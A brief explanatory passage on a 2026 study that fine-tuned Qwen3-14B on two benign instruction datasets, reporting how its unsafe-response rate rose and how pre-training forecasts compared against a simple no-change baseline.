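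Fine-tuning can make a model respond unsafely more often even when the data has no explicitly harmful content. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-14B, already an assistant, on two such instruction datasets. Its rate of unsafe responses rose from 40.75% to 44.85% with the dataset that didn't mention safety, and to 41.85% with the one that did. A forecast made from the data before training put the rates at 52.10% and 47.25%, respectively. The forecast was right about which dataset would do more harm, but guessing that the rate would stay at 40.75% would have been closer in both cases. A comparison of forecasts should include that guess as a baseline, along with a forecast from the training data.
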